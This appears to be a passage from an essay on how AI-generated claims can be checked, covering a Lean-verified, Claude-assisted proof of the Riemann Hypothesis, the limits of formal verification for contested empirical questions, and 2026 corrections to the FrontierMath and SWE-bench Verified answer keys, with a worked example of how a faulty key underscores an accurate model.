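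No human fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so most mathematicians who believe it are deferring. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean has verified it is basically an appeal to authority. He is right, but Lean is an unusual authority because it has no stake in the outcome, its rules are public, and an error by the AI that wrote the proof doesn't make an error by the checker more likely.

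This check works for few contested claims. A program could verify that Spencer Pratt's vote total was the sum of the recorded batches, or that a study's conclusion follows from its data under stated assumptions. A Lean proof could establish that mask mandates worked *if* the regions studied were otherwise comparable, but people would still dispute that assumption.

### When the answer key is wrong

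Researchers have to use questions with known answers to validate all of these checks, as well as the experiments with human judges. In 2026, corrections to two well-known benchmarks showed how unreliable those answers can be, even in technical fields, where they should be easiest to get right.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. In June, Epoch AI published a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix faults in real software, and automatic tests score each fix. In February, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because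 the audit left out the problems that models usually passed.

A faulty key does most damage when the models are good. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions and the key on 90%, that their errors are independent, and that they never make the same mistake. They will disagree on 14.5% of the questions. The model will be right, and the key wrong, in

(0.95 × 0.10) / 0.145 ≈ 66%

of those cases. A researcher who counts every disagreement as the model's error will score it at 85.5% instead of 95%. Worse, training a model to match the key would teach it the key's mistakes.

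The sensible response is to have experts recheck the disagreements without telling them which answer came from the key. For mathematics problems or software, this will usually reveal which answer was wrong. But for the effect of mask mandates, the experts would be the same people who disagreed in the first place.
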